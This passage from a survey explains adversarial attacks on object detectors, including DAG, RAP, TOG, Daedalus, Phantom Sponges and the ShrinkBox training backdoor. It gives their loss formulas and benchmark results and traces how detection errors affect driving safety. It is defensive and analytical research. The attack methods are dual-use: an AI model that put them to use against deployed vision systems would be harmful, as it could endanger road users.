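Winter and colleagues describe ShiftAttack, which deliberately exploits this weakness by raising the confidence of poorly fitting boxes until they replace better ones. Detectors such as DETR and DINO don't use NMS, so relabelling a box can't restore a lower-scoring box that NMS would have removed. In Faster R-CNN, the RPN's own NMS ranks proposals by objectness, so a perturbation that changes objectness scores can make the detector delete a good proposal before classifying it.

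### The perturbed image produces new proposals

A two-stage detector generates new proposals from the perturbed image, and these are mainly an obstacle for DAG. But they can also damage boxes, because a new proposal may lie further from the object than the old one did.

The second stage can repair some of this with its own correction. Faster R-CNN lost less than five points when Ren and colleagues removed the RPN's box corrections, so it can tolerate rather badly placed proposals, at least at an IoU threshold of 0.5. However, the second stage learns to correct only proposals that already overlap an object reasonably well.

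*DetectorDetective*, a tool by Vellaichamy, Hull and colleagues, displays the internal maps of Faster R-CNN for a clean image and an attacked one. The attack is PGD, not DAG. In one photograph of a train, the label stays correct but the box moves and becomes narrower. This shift seems to come from the RPN. The fine-scale feature maps of the two images look much alike, but the RPN's coarse-scale map of box corrections differs clearly. Its active area is horizontal, like the train, on the clean image and tilted on the attacked one.

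In another photograph, the only object is a kite, but after the attack the detector reports many objects in the empty sky. The fine-scale features are scattered across the sky, and the RPN's objectness map responds to them. These examples are single images, and comparing the maps shows where the maps differ but not which difference caused the error. Still, the examples make it plausible that the RPN can turn disturbed features into a misplaced box or a box where there is no object.

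SSD and YOLOv3 avoid this problem because their candidates start from fixed positions. DINO is closer to Faster R-CNN here because it uses the image's features to choose where its anchor boxes start.

### Labels and boxes depend on the same features

Every detector discussed here computes its labels and boxes from shared features, so a perturbation meant to change one can also change the other. The detectors differ in how much of the computation is shared. In Faster R-CNN with VGG-16, the class and box outputs of the second stage share every layer except the last. DETR computes both from the same list of numbers for each query. YOLOX separates them earlier, with several layers for each task after the backbone.

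A small change d to the image changes the box loss by approximately

g_box · d,

where g_box is the gradient of the box loss with respect to the pixels. For an image with two pixels, let the gradient of the class loss be (2, 1) and that of the box loss (1, −1). An attack on the class loss with a largest change of 0.5 takes the step (0.5, 0.25), which raises the box loss by 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. An attack on the boxes would take the step (0.5, −0.5) and raise the box loss by 1.0. The label attack therefore does a quarter as much damage to the boxes without aiming at them. If the box gradient were (−1, 1), the same step would slightly improve the boxes.

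This calculation leaves out boxes that already fit perfectly, where the smooth L1 loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Moving such a box in any direction makes the fit worse. Almost any disturbance of the features can therefore make a well-fitting box slightly less accurate, whereas an attack has to push class scores towards a decision boundary to change a label.

Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, tested whether attacking the class loss also damages boxes and whether attacking the box loss also damages labels. They attacked SSD with a VGG-16 backbone on PASCAL VOC images, using a single gradient step of up to 8 grey levels on one of the two losses. For candidates whose default boxes had an IoU above 0.5 with a true object, they measured the share with the right class and the average IoU of the predicted boxes. Each attack lowered both measures.

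Zhang and Wang give two reasons why an attack on one loss can harm a whole detector: the shared network and NMS, which uses both scores and positions. They measured the boxes before NMS, and SSD has no proposals or separate box corrections for each class, so their measurement isolates the shared network's effect on IoU. However, they compared the attacks only with clean images, not with random perturbations of the same size, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss in IoU comes from ordinary image degradation.

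They also compared the two gradients pixel by pixel. The gradients differed in size and often in direction, though some directions matched. They then started many attacks from random points near one image and plotted the resulting adversarial images in two dimensions. The images from the class loss and those from the box loss formed overlapping groups, each with a large region of its own. So a label attack should do some damage to boxes, but less than an attack aimed at them.

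The partial conflict may explain why adding a box term doesn't always help. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021), which uses adversarial images as extra training data, found that attacking the combined loss gave results about the same as or worse than attacking the class loss alone. Its explanation is that the two kinds of perturbation can partly cancel each other out. But it measured how useful the images were for training, not how badly they fooled a detector.

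Mean average precision does not show these differences. With perturbations of at most 8 grey levels, Zhang and Wang lowered a standard SSD's score from 72.1 to 1.5 by attacking the class loss, to 0.0 by attacking the box loss, and to 0.3 with DAG.

In individual images, a class-loss attack of only 2 grey levels caused the detector to mislabel a dining table, though the table's box stayed roughly in place. The detector also missed a horse and a person, and detected a chair that wasn't there. The false boxes did not line up well with any of the main objects.

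An attacker who wants to change labels without disturbing boxes has to account for the boxes when computing the perturbation. In the mislabelling version of TOG, Chow and colleagues set a target output with new labels but the original boxes, and the attack lowers the detector's full loss for that output. Unlike DAG's loss, this loss has box and objectness terms, which help keep the boxes in place while the labels change.

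The following table shows which of these routes exist in each type of detector.

| Route from label attack to box damage | Faster R-CNN | SSD and YOLOv3 | DETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new label selects another box correction | yes | no | no |
| NMS keeps a worse-fitting box | yes | yes | no |
| The perturbed image produces new proposals | yes | no | no |
| Labels and boxes share features | yes | yes | yes |

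### What other label attacks do to detection and labelling

Winter and colleagues' tests of two label attacks, EBAD and CAA, provide the best figures on how such attacks affect boxes and confidence scores. Both attacks use YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN to compute their perturbations. In these tests, EBAD also queries YOLOv3 to refine the result. The table shows how much the attacks reduced each clean score, as a percentage of that score, at a strength setting of 30 grey levels and an IoU threshold of 0.5.

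| Attack and detector | Drop in AP_loc | Drop in CSR | Drop in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD on YOLOv3 | 19.5% | 51.0% | 74.5% |
| EBAD on Faster R-CNN | 21.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| EBAD on DETR | 20.1% | 34.3% | 53.9% |
| CAA on YOLOv3 | 52.1% | 67.8% | 92.1% |
| CAA on Faster R-CNN | 59.7% | 80.7% | 95.7% |
| CAA on DETR | 35.2% | 28.7% | 54.7% |

On YOLOv3, EBAD lowers CSR from 85.8 to 42.0 but AP_loc only from 79.6 to 64.1. Many objects therefore lose their correct label but keep a box that overlaps them well enough. Mean average precision falls further than either measure, partly because each wrong label also adds a false alarm to another class.

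Objects that disappeared, scores that changed order and duplicate boxes may all have contributed to the 19.5% drop in AP_loc, so the drop doesn't mean that a fifth of the boxes moved. In the pedestrian example, box B is a duplicate that becomes a false alarm once the evaluator merges the classes.

Image degradation is probably not the main cause. When Winter and colleagues raised EBAD's budget from 10 to 50 grey levels, the images became far more distorted, but AP_loc on YOLOv3 fell only from 64.7 to 64.0. If the damage came mostly from poor image quality, it should have grown with the distortion.

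CAA does much more harm to AP_loc. Winter and colleagues say this is because CAA manipulates context, such as which objects usually appear together, and can therefore make the detector report objects that aren't there. Much of the drop may therefore come from boxes around nonexistent objects rather than badly placed boxes.

Shared features seem to be enough for a label attack to harm more than labels. EBAD lowered AP_loc by about as much on DETR as on Faster R-CNN, although DETR has no NMS, proposals or class-specific corrections. This comparison is loose because neither attack used DETR to compute its perturbations and AP_loc can fall for several reasons. The same attacks affected YOLOX and DINO too little to show much about how the damage spreads in those detectors. EBAD lowered AP_loc by 8.4% and CSR by 10.7% on YOLOX, and both by less than 4% on DINO.

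Other work also suggests that labels are easier to corrupt than boxes. Vellaichamy and colleagues show an attack that changes a bear's label to "dog" while its box stays in place. *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* likewise found that boxes deviated less than labels in SSD models trained to resist attack. This may be partly because a small change in scores can replace one label with another, while a box moves gradually and can move some way before its IoU falls below 0.5.

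EBAD doesn't rely on context, so it is probably closer to DAG than CAA is. But DAG should lower AP_loc even if box placement doesn't change, because it is meant to erase every object whose assigned wrong label is "background". It may also erase other objects, because "background" is probably the closest wrong class for many loosely fitting proposals.

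## Attacks aimed at objectness, boxes and duplicate removal

DAG's loss contains only class scores, so any harm to boxes is a side effect. Other attacks put objectness scores, box corrections or internal features into the loss, and several of them target NMS.

### RAP: spoiling the proposals

A two-stage detector can't label an object if no proposal covers it. Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, use this in an attack called RAP, whose loss depends only on the RPN. If s is a proposal's objectness score and Δx, Δy, Δw and Δh are its four box corrections, RAP changes the image to lower

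L = Σ [log s + (Δx − τ)² + (Δy − τ)² + (Δw − τ)² + (Δh − τ)²].

The sum covers proposals with an objectness score above 0.4 and an IoU above 0.1 with a true object. Lowering log s makes the RPN classify the region as background. The squared terms pull the corrections towards τ, a very large offset of 100,000, so the box moves away from the object and grows.

With that value of τ, the slope of (Δx − τ)² with respect to Δx is about −200,000, while the slope of log s with respect to the RPN's raw objectness output is 1 − s, which is at most 1. RAP rescales the summed gradient to a fixed length in every round, so if the code follows the formula, the box terms probably dominate and the objectness term hardly affects the direction of the step.

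On 3,000 COCO images, RAP lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN with VGG-16 from 59.2 to 5.1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and from 47.3 to 3.1 at 0.7. Random noise lowered mAP by less than a point. RAP's effect is also far larger than the drop of about five points that Ren and colleagues found when they removed the RPN's box corrections. Wrong corrections do more harm than missing ones, and the perturbation probably also corrupts the second stage's class scores.

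DAG usually stops early because it has flipped every target. RAP similarly stops when no proposal passes both tests, but in Li and colleagues' experiments every run reached the limit of 210 rounds. Some proposals on the objects therefore still had fairly high objectness scores at the end.

### TOG: all three losses, or one at a time

TOG, a family of attacks by Chow and colleagues, doesn't need an RPN. Its general version raises the sum of the objectness, box and class losses, the same sum that training lowers. Like PGD, it takes repeated steps based on the gradient's sign and keeps the perturbation within a size limit.

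The specialised versions change the loss or its target. To make objects vanish, TOG lowers the objectness loss computed as if the image were empty. To fabricate objects, it raises this loss, so the two attacks start with the same gradient but step in opposite directions.

The vanishing attack reduced a Faster R-CNN's mAP from 67.37 to 0.14. Fabrication reduced it to 1.24, and mislabelling to 1.44 or 2.14, depending on how the attacker chose the wrong labels. Although these scores are similar, Chow and colleagues counted far fewer detections than normal after the vanishing attack, far more after fabrication, and about the usual number after mislabelling.

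The mislabelling tests also show that causing any wrong label is easier than causing a particular one. When the attacker chose the class that the detector ranked least likely, nearly every object lost its correct label, but fewer than 80% received the chosen one. DAG has the easier task because its stopping rule accepts any wrong class.

### UEA: training a network to make the perturbations

DAG, RAP and TOG start afresh on each image and need many passes through the detector. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018), Wei, Liang and colleagues introduced UEA, which instead trains a second network, the generator, to turn any image into an adversarial one in a single pass.

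The generator's training loss includes DAG's class term and a feature term. Chow and colleagues write the feature term as a sum over several layers of the backbone:

Σ ‖A ∘ (F − R)‖.

Here F is the layer's feature map, R is a fixed map of random numbers, A is a set of weights based on the RPN's proposals, and ∘ is element-wise multiplication. Lowering this term pulls the features in the weighted regions towards noise, which can corrupt everything the detector computes from them. Another term, from a network trained to distinguish altered images from real ones, pushes the generator towards realistic images.

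### Four attacks on one detector

Chow and colleagues ran the four attacks on the same Faster R-CNN, using the PASCAL VOC test set. The times include 0.14 seconds for detection.

| Attack | Loss contains | mAP after attack | Seconds per image | Largest change, in grey levels | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | objectness, box, class | 2.64 | 1.68 | 8 | 0.862 |
| DAG | class | 3.56 | 7.99 | 6 | 0.999 |
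| RAP | objectness and box, in the RPN | 4.78 | 4.04 | 21 | 0.994 |
| UEA | class and features | 18.07 | 0.17 | 87 | 0.652 |

TOG, DAG and RAP all leave the detector close to useless, so the differences between their scores matter little. UEA looks weaker mainly because its generator produces images of 300 by 300 pixels, which Chow and colleagues had to enlarge to 600 by 600 for this detector. When they ran the detector at 300 by 300, UEA lowered mAP from 65.33 to 3.86.

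The attacks differ much more in speed and in how visible their changes are. UEA alters an image in only about 0.03 seconds, excluding the time spent training the generator, but its changes are by far the most visible. DAG is the slowest, and its changes are the least visible. Chow and colleagues attribute the difference in time to the number of rounds: TOG needs 10, while RAP and DAG need more than 30. Each TOG round takes about 0.15 seconds. At that speed, DAG could complete about 50 rounds in its measured time, which is close to the averages of 41 to 47 that Xie and colleagues reported.

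More rounds can produce a fainter perturbation partly because of how each attack takes its steps. Suppose the gap between the scores of the right and wrong classes is 2.9 and depends on 100 pixel values. Changing the first value by one grey level narrows the gap by 1, while the same change to any of the other 99 narrows it by only 0.02.

- A sign step like TOG's moves all 100 values by one grey level. This narrows the gap by 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so one round is enough. The L2 norm of the perturbation is 10.
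- A proportional step like DAG's moves the first value by 0.5 and each of the others by 0.01. This narrows the gap by only 0.52, so the attack needs six rounds. The first value ends up 3 grey levels from where it started and the others 0.06, and the L2 norm is about 3.1.

The proportional attack has six times the effect with less than a third of the L2 norm. Its largest single change is bigger, but it leaves most of the image almost untouched.

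Stopping early also keeps a perturbation small. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024) stop the attack when either the distortion or the success rate reaches a value the attacker has chosen. The attack raises the detector's total loss but changes pixels only inside the boxes that the detector currently reports. Once the detector no longer reports an object, the attack leaves that area alone unless another box overlaps it, much as DAG drops a target once the detector misclassifies it.

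Their measure of distortion is one minus the normalised cross-correlation of the two images. It ignores uniform changes in brightness and contrast, so halving every pixel value would count as no distortion. Gradient attacks don't normally produce such changes, so this limitation may matter little here, but it makes the figures hard to compare with L2 or SSIM values.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) later found a different order in *NumbOD*. They attacked a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, limiting DAG, TOG and PGD to changes of at most 8 grey levels and running RAP with its original settings. All scores use an IoU threshold of 0.5.

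| Attack | mAP on COCO | mAP on PASCAL VOC |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50.98 | 74.45 |
| DAG | 3.36 | 5.44 |
| PGD | 3.96 | 7.46 |
| TOG | 8.90 | 5.25 |
| RAP | 11.30 | 47.46 |

DAG clearly beats TOG on COCO and roughly ties with it on PASCAL VOC, so the small advantage Chow and colleagues found for TOG doesn't generalise. PGD, which comes from image classification, does almost as well as DAG. RAP's COCO score is close to the 10.5 that Li and colleagues reported for the same backbone. Its PASCAL VOC score is far higher than in Chow and colleagues' test, and Zhou and colleagues don't explain why.

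### Daedalus: boxes too small to overlap

NMS deletes a box only if it overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) exploits this by shrinking the boxes. Two 100-by-100-pixel boxes on the same car, with centres 20 pixels apart horizontally, have an IoU of 0.67, so NMS with a threshold of 0.5 keeps only one. If an attack shrinks both to 20 by 20 pixels without moving their centres, they touch but don't overlap, and NMS keeps both.

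The attack also has to get the boxes past the confidence filter. For each candidate of the classes under attack, the Daedalus loss is

(c − 1)² + (area of the box / area of the image)²,

where c is the candidate's confidence. Averaged over all these candidates and lowered step by step, it drives confidence towards 1 and area towards 0. YOLOv3 outputs 10,647 candidates for an image of 416 by 416 pixels, so the result can be a dense swarm of small, confident boxes.

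Wang and colleagues also tried lowering the IoU between every pair of boxes directly. The 10,647 candidate boxes can form up to 57 million pairs, and this version took about 40 minutes per image. Shrinking the boxes took 22 minutes and succeeded more often at the higher strength settings. Both methods were much slower than DAG, which took 8 seconds.

On YOLOv3, at least 90% of the reported boxes were false at the weakest setting, and up to 99.9% were false at stronger ones. The mAP, which was between 45 and 59 before the attack, fell to zero at all but the weakest settings. However, each setting was tested on only ten images, and two of them on a further hundred. A shrunken box still counts as false when its label is correct, because it overlaps too little of the object. For example, a 20-by-20 box inside a 100-by-100 object has an IoU of 0.04.

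Changing the NMS threshold or switching to soft-NMS made little difference. Soft-NMS lowers the scores of overlapping boxes instead of deleting the boxes, so it doesn't change any scores if the boxes don't overlap.

### Phantom Sponges: slowing the detector down

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) floods NMS with so many candidates that the detector takes longer to process each image. Most of the real detections survive, so the attack may go unnoticed for longer. It uses a single universal perturbation, which the attacker can add to a video without computing a new one for each frame.

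The loss is a weighted sum of three parts:

λ₁ × (shortfall in confidence) + λ₂ × (average box area) + λ₃ × (1 − IoU with the original detections).

The first part raises the scores of candidates below the confidence threshold of 0.25, but only up to the threshold. The second shrinks the boxes so that duplicate removal doesn't delete them for overlapping. The third keeps the original objects detectable.

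The first and third parts conflict, so Shapira and colleagues set λ₃ to 1 − λ₁. With λ₁ at 1, 19,200 candidates reached NMS but the detector kept only 18% of the original objects. With λ₁ at 0.7, the figures were 13,800 and 56%. The version they highlight increased processing time by 45% and kept 77% of the objects. In a separate video test, the frame rate fell from about 40 to about 16 frames per second. Random perturbations of the same size slightly reduced the time spent on NMS.

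The worst-case running time of NMS is quadratic, although they describe it as factorial. If no box deletes another, NMS compares the first of n boxes with n − 1 others, the second with n − 2, and so on, for a total of n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. That is 4,950 for 100 boxes and about 184 million for 19,200. *Can't Slow me Down* (2024), a paper on defending against such attacks, also gives quadratic growth once the number of candidates passes a certain level.

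Detectors without NMS, such as DETR, don't have this weakness. DETR always outputs 100 slots, so an attack can fill the empty ones with false objects but can't create thousands of extra boxes for a later step to sort.

### OSFD: distorting the features

OSFD changes the features from which the detector computes all its outputs, rather than targeting a chosen output. Winter and colleagues write that it suppresses the features that matter most for an object and amplifies those around it, which creates false detections. It also alters the images while computing the perturbation, which helps the perturbation work on other detectors. In their benchmark, it took an average of 44 seconds per image.

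OSFD and Phantom Sponges produce very different results on the benchmark's separate measures. The table shows how much of each clean score each attack removed. The Phantom Sponges perturbation comes from YOLOv3 in every row.

| Attack and detector | Drop in AP_loc | Drop in CSR | Drop in mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 and tested on it | 93.5% | 70.2% | 91.3% |
| OSFD, made on Faster R-CNN and tested on it | 97.5% | 72.9% | 95.7% |
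| OSFD, made on YOLOv3 and tested on DETR | 93.9% | 66.7% | 89.5% |
| Phantom Sponges on YOLOv3 | 10.1% | 11.4% | 16.0% |
| Phantom Sponges on Faster R-CNN | 11.4% | 10.0% | 17.2% |
| Phantom Sponges on DETR | 12.5% | 8.3% | 18.4% |

OSFD reduces AP_loc more than it reduces CSR, whereas the label attack EBAD does the opposite. Confident false boxes probably explain much of the gap, which is consistent with how OSFD works.

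Phantom Sponges is designed to add thousands of boxes, but it lowers AP_loc by only about a tenth. This may be because its loss does not reward raising a phantom box's confidence above 0.25, so most phantoms should rank below the real objects, where they hardly affect average precision. Daedalus pushes confidence towards 1 and should lower AP_loc far more, but Winter and colleagues did not test it.

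Winter and colleagues attribute the small drop in CSR to the attack's aim of preserving the original detections. But they ran it with λ₁ at 1. If their code sets λ₃ to 1 − λ₁, as in the original paper, the term that protects real objects had no weight. Shapira and colleagues kept only 18% of the objects with that setting, so the perturbation may have worked poorly in the benchmark. The losses on DETR, which has no NMS to overload, are about as large as those on YOLOv3, so some of the damage may be ordinary image degradation. They did not report how long the detectors took to process the attacked images, so their results don't show whether the attack achieved its main purpose of slowing the detectors down.

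### Lowering the score, the overlap, or both

ShiftAttack keeps the label but raises the score of a badly placed box so that NMS selects it. Winter and colleagues count a success when an object has lost every correct box but still has a misplaced box with the right label. Software that only checks whether a pedestrian is present would not detect the error.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that an attack that only lowers scores can do the same by accident. The mAP drops, but the detector still reports the person. They study patches, which are visible patterns that cover part of an object.

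They also tried a loss containing only the IoU between the predicted box and the person, but it did not hide the person in any image. The attack could lower the IoU to about 0.6, but the confidence stayed high, so the detector still reported the person with a slightly misplaced box. Lowering only the confidence works better, but it leaves a well-placed box among the candidates, just below the threshold, and a system with a lower threshold could still report it.

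Their joint loss therefore multiplies three numbers for each of the ten highest-scoring candidates,

objectness × probability of "person" × IoU with the largest person in the image,

and lowers the largest of the ten products. An invented example shows what the IoU adds. Partway through an attack, the detector has these candidates:

| Candidate | Confidence | IoU with the chosen person | Product |
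|---|---|---|---|
| well-placed box, already suppressed | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| looser box on the same person | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| box on another person | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Once one person's box has been suppressed, a loss that lowers only the highest confidence would next target the other person's box. The joint loss instead targets the looser box around the first person, which is about to replace the suppressed one.

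Cao and colleagues compared losses on YOLOv3 and found that IoU alone didn't help, IoU combined with either score did, and the product of IoU and both scores worked best. In their main tests, their patches computed on YOLOv2 lowered that detector's mAP to 12.83, while T-SEA, an earlier attack that lowers only objectness, reduced it to 20.71. By their stricter measure, which counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them, the new method succeeded 71% of the time and T-SEA 67%. The new method also pads some of the training images to a larger size, so the loss may not account for the whole gain.

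Attacks on boxes alone can work, even though the IoU-only loss failed. Zhou and colleagues' NumbOD attack can change the whole image. Its loss pulls the predicted boxes towards the top left corner of the image, lowers the probability of the true class and raises that of "background". Two further terms concentrate the perturbation in fine texture. On COCO, this attack lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 50.98 to 0.38. Without the class term, the box and texture terms still lowered it to 8.67. Zhang and Wang had earlier reduced SSD's mAP to zero by attacking only its box loss.

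Removing NumbOD's box term instead raised mAP only from 0.38 to 0.41. This small change is weak evidence that the term does little, because the class term has 100 times its weight in the loss and an mAP so close to zero can't show where the remaining boxes are. Finding out what the box term adds would require measuring how well those boxes fit the objects with and without it, ignoring their labels.

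## What detection errors do to vehicles and other safety-relevant systems

A vehicle's software processes a detector's output in several steps before the vehicle brakes or steers. In a typical camera-based design, the software first estimates each object's distance from its box. A tracker then links the boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, and a planner uses the objects' positions, speeds and sometimes labels to choose an action. A detection error can grow, shrink or disappear at any of these steps.

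### Box size and distance

A single camera doesn't measure distance, so some driver-assistance systems estimate it from the size of the box. If a car is 1.5 metres tall and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, the height of the box in pixels is 1,500 divided by the distance in metres. At 30 metres the box is 50 pixels tall. If an error shrinks it to 43 pixels, the car seems to be 35 metres away.

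If the width shrinks in proportion and the smaller box lies inside the true one, the IoU is (30/35)², or 0.73, so the box still counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5. For a car 10 metres away, the same 5-metre error would shrink the box's width and height by a third and lower the IoU to 0.44. A fixed IoU threshold therefore allows much larger distance errors for far objects than for near ones.

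Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues (2025) deliberately caused this error in *ShrinkBox*, using a backdoor rather than a perturbation attack like DAG. They put a patch on some of the cars in the training images and shrank the boxes around those cars enough to make the cars seem 5 metres further away. The trained detector then drew shrunken boxes around cars with the patch but normal boxes around other cars.

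DECADE is a network that estimates distance from detections. Its mean error for cars with the patch rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres when half of the eligible training cars had the patch, which was the largest effect. When 10% to 20% had it, the error was about 5 metres. The attack was designed to produce a 5-metre shift, so these figures show that it worked as designed, but not how far a perturbation like DAG's would move a distance estimate.

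Shahzad and colleagues report that mAP hardly changes when they alter 5% or more of the eligible cars. But they score the shrunken predictions against annotations they shrank in the same way. In one of their examples, a box loses 34% of its area, so its IoU with the true box is at most 0.66. Such a box can pass a threshold of 0.5, but it fails at least six of COCO's ten thresholds. A test with correct annotations and strict thresholds could therefore reveal the damage if the test images contained the trigger.

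The direction of a distance error matters as well as its size. A vehicle that places an obstacle too near may brake too early, while one that places it too far away may brake too late. IoU treats the two alike. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, use a score that penalises a three-dimensional box only if it leaves part of the object uncovered or lies further away than the object does. For a point on a car 20 metres away, a prediction of 25 metres scores 20/25, or 0.8, while a prediction of 16 metres scores the full 1. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the ratio. To behave as the text describes, it has to take the smaller.)

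### Boxes over time

A tracker such as SORT predicts where each known object will appear in the next frame, then matches the new boxes to these predictions. If the detector misses a car in one frame, the tracker can keep predicting its position and match it again in the next frame, so an isolated miss does much less harm than several in a row.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five existing attacks that hide STOP signs from object detectors. On average, the attacks succeeded against the detectors about 45% of the time. They also measured detection rates on a real road and fed them into a simulated vehicle with a tracker, planner and controls. At 25 to 35 miles per hour, the simulated vehicle never crossed the stop line illegally.

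The tracker always registered the sign before the vehicle reached its minimum braking distance, because the attacks were weakest at the distances where the vehicle most needed to detect it. For example, braking from 30 miles per hour takes about 15 metres, and under one attack YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames taken 15 to 20 metres away. An attack designed around the whole vehicle raised violations by around 70% (presumably percentage points, since the rate had been zero).

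Their simulation may understate the danger from the earlier attacks because it dropped detections at random, independently in each frame. Under that assumption, an attack that hides a sign in 60% of frames has only a 0.6% chance of hiding it in ten given frames in a row. But a printed pattern looks almost the same from one frame to the next, so real misses probably come in runs.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) examines consecutive missed detections with LiDAR (a laser sensor) instead of a camera. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of the highway runs ended in a collision. The vehicle reappeared before the crash, but the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 17 metres in that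 time.

False boxes can also disrupt tracking. Wu, Chan and colleagues (*Adversarial Tracking*, 2026) attacked YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 in simulated driving scenes with a loss that, like Daedalus's, rewards small, confident boxes. They updated the perturbation with one gradient step per frame and passed the detections to four trackers. They measured tracking performance with HOTA, the geometric mean of detection accuracy and association accuracy (how consistently the tracker keeps each object's identity). HOTA fell from 53–56% to 15–17% with YOLOv3 and to 25–27% with YOLOv4.

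A second score, MOTA, is

1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / (true objects).

Its worst value was −773%, which means that there were almost nine errors for every true object.

These scores don't show that the trackers lost the real cars. If false boxes lower detection accuracy from 0.50 to 0.05 while association accuracy stays at 0.60, HOTA falls from 0.55 to 0.17, even if the tracker still follows every real car. When Wu and colleagues used one perturbation for all frames, YOLOv3 labeled most of the false objects as birds and YOLOv4 labeled most of them as chairs. Driving software that tracks vehicles often filters out birds and chairs, but false cars in the vehicle's lane would be much harder to filter.

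### From objects to actions

Most objects in a street scene don't affect what the vehicle should do next. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies a braking controller that gives each object a "demand" based on its distance, sideways extent and time to collision, and acts on the largest one.

Suppose such a controller brakes hard at a demand of 5 or more, slows down at 2 or more, and otherwise keeps its speed. The scene contains only a car ahead with a demand of 6 and nine parked cars with demands below 1. If the detector misses only the car ahead, its recall is 0.9, but the vehicle keeps its speed instead of braking hard. If it misses the nine parked cars instead, recall falls to 0.1, but the vehicle still brakes hard.

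This controller doesn't use labels in its calculation, so if DAG changes a car's label to "bus" and the box stays in place, the braking demand stays the same. But if the new label is "background" or a class that the software ignores, such as "chair", the car drops out of the calculation. DAG chooses the wrong label at random, and that choice can determine whether the vehicle brakes. Labels have more effect on a planner that leaves extra room for pedestrians or predicts that cyclists and lorries will move differently.

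Pham and colleagues also add hypothetical objects to the scene and rerun the controller to find where an unseen object would change its action. They then process at high resolution only those places and the detections that led to the current action. On three driving datasets, this used about a quarter of the pixels and gave the same action as processing the whole image at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames. A moderate drop in mAP, such as DAG causes when it transfers to another detector, may therefore come entirely from objects that don't affect the controller's action. A direct DAG attack makes the detector mislabel nearly every object, probably including those that do affect it.

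A missed object and an invented one have different consequences. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure both by how much braking they cause. If the vehicle closes on an object at speed v from a distance R, reacts after t seconds, and the object doesn't accelerate or brake, the deceleration needed to avoid a collision is

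v² / (2(R − vt)).

A vehicle travelling at 14 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour) with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds must brake at 2.7 m/s² to avoid hitting a stationary car 40 metres ahead. If the detector doesn't detect the car until it is 20 metres away, the vehicle must brake at 6.2 m/s². At 12 metres, it must brake at 12.6 m/s², which exceeds the 10 m/s² that the researchers take as the physical limit.

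The speed a vehicle loses by braking for an object that isn't there is estimated by multiplying the average braking demand by how long the false detection lasts. One false detection lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the vehicle by about 26 kilometres per hour. Such braking is less dangerous than hitting a real car, though sudden braking can lead to a rear-end collision.

Kaul and colleagues examined errors made without any attack and found that 65% to 93% fell below their thresholds for a critical error. That range may not hold under attack, since an attacker can try to cause critical errors.

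A misplaced box can be critical if it crosses a lane boundary. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), vehicles share LiDAR data and an attacker falsifies another car's position. In simulation, shifting a car's apparent position from the next lane into the victim's lane caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads. Shifting a stopped car's apparent position out of the victim's lane delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases, and in the worst case left 0.1 seconds before a collision. DAG uses a different sensor and method, but a camera system that made the same position error would give its planner the same false information.

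Correct detection doesn't guarantee safe driving either. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examines simulated collisions, none involving a perturbation attack, of DiffusionDrive, which plans a driving path from camera images. DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user in 95.9% of its collisions, and SparseDrive, a similar model, in 95.8%. The paper concludes that planning is the bottleneck, but it defined detection as a recall of at least 0.5 at distances of 5 to 35 metres, which doesn't measure how accurately the boxes were placed. In a different test, Liao and colleagues trained SparseDrive to cover the near side of objects more accurately, which reduced its collision rate by nearly 30%.

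### Accuracy and collisions

*Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison of accuracy and safety under attack. The researchers attacked DSGN and Stereo R-CNN, two detectors that use a pair of cameras to place boxes in three dimensions. The perturbations changed no pixel value by more than 4 grey levels. For each of 600 road scenes, a planner used the detections to choose a path, and the researchers checked whether that path led to a collision.

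| Detector and attack | AP on easy objects | Collision rate, changing to the right lane |
|---|---|---|
| DSGN, no attack | 70.9 | 1.7% |
| DSGN, one weak step | 22.0 | 2.3% |
| DSGN, three weak steps | almost 0 | 3.6% |

The attack destroyed DSGN's accuracy but added only about two percentage points to the collision rate, mainly because nearly all the false objects appeared at the roadside, outside the vehicle's path. The researchers suspected that the rougher texture there made false objects easier to create. When they replaced it with the texture of the road surface, the false objects disappeared in the examples they show.

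The strict accuracy measure, which required a three-dimensional IoU of 0.7, probably contributed too. A box 4 metres long that sits 1 metre too far back has an IoU of 3/5, or 0.6, so it counts as an error, although a planner would still avoid most of the space the car occupies.

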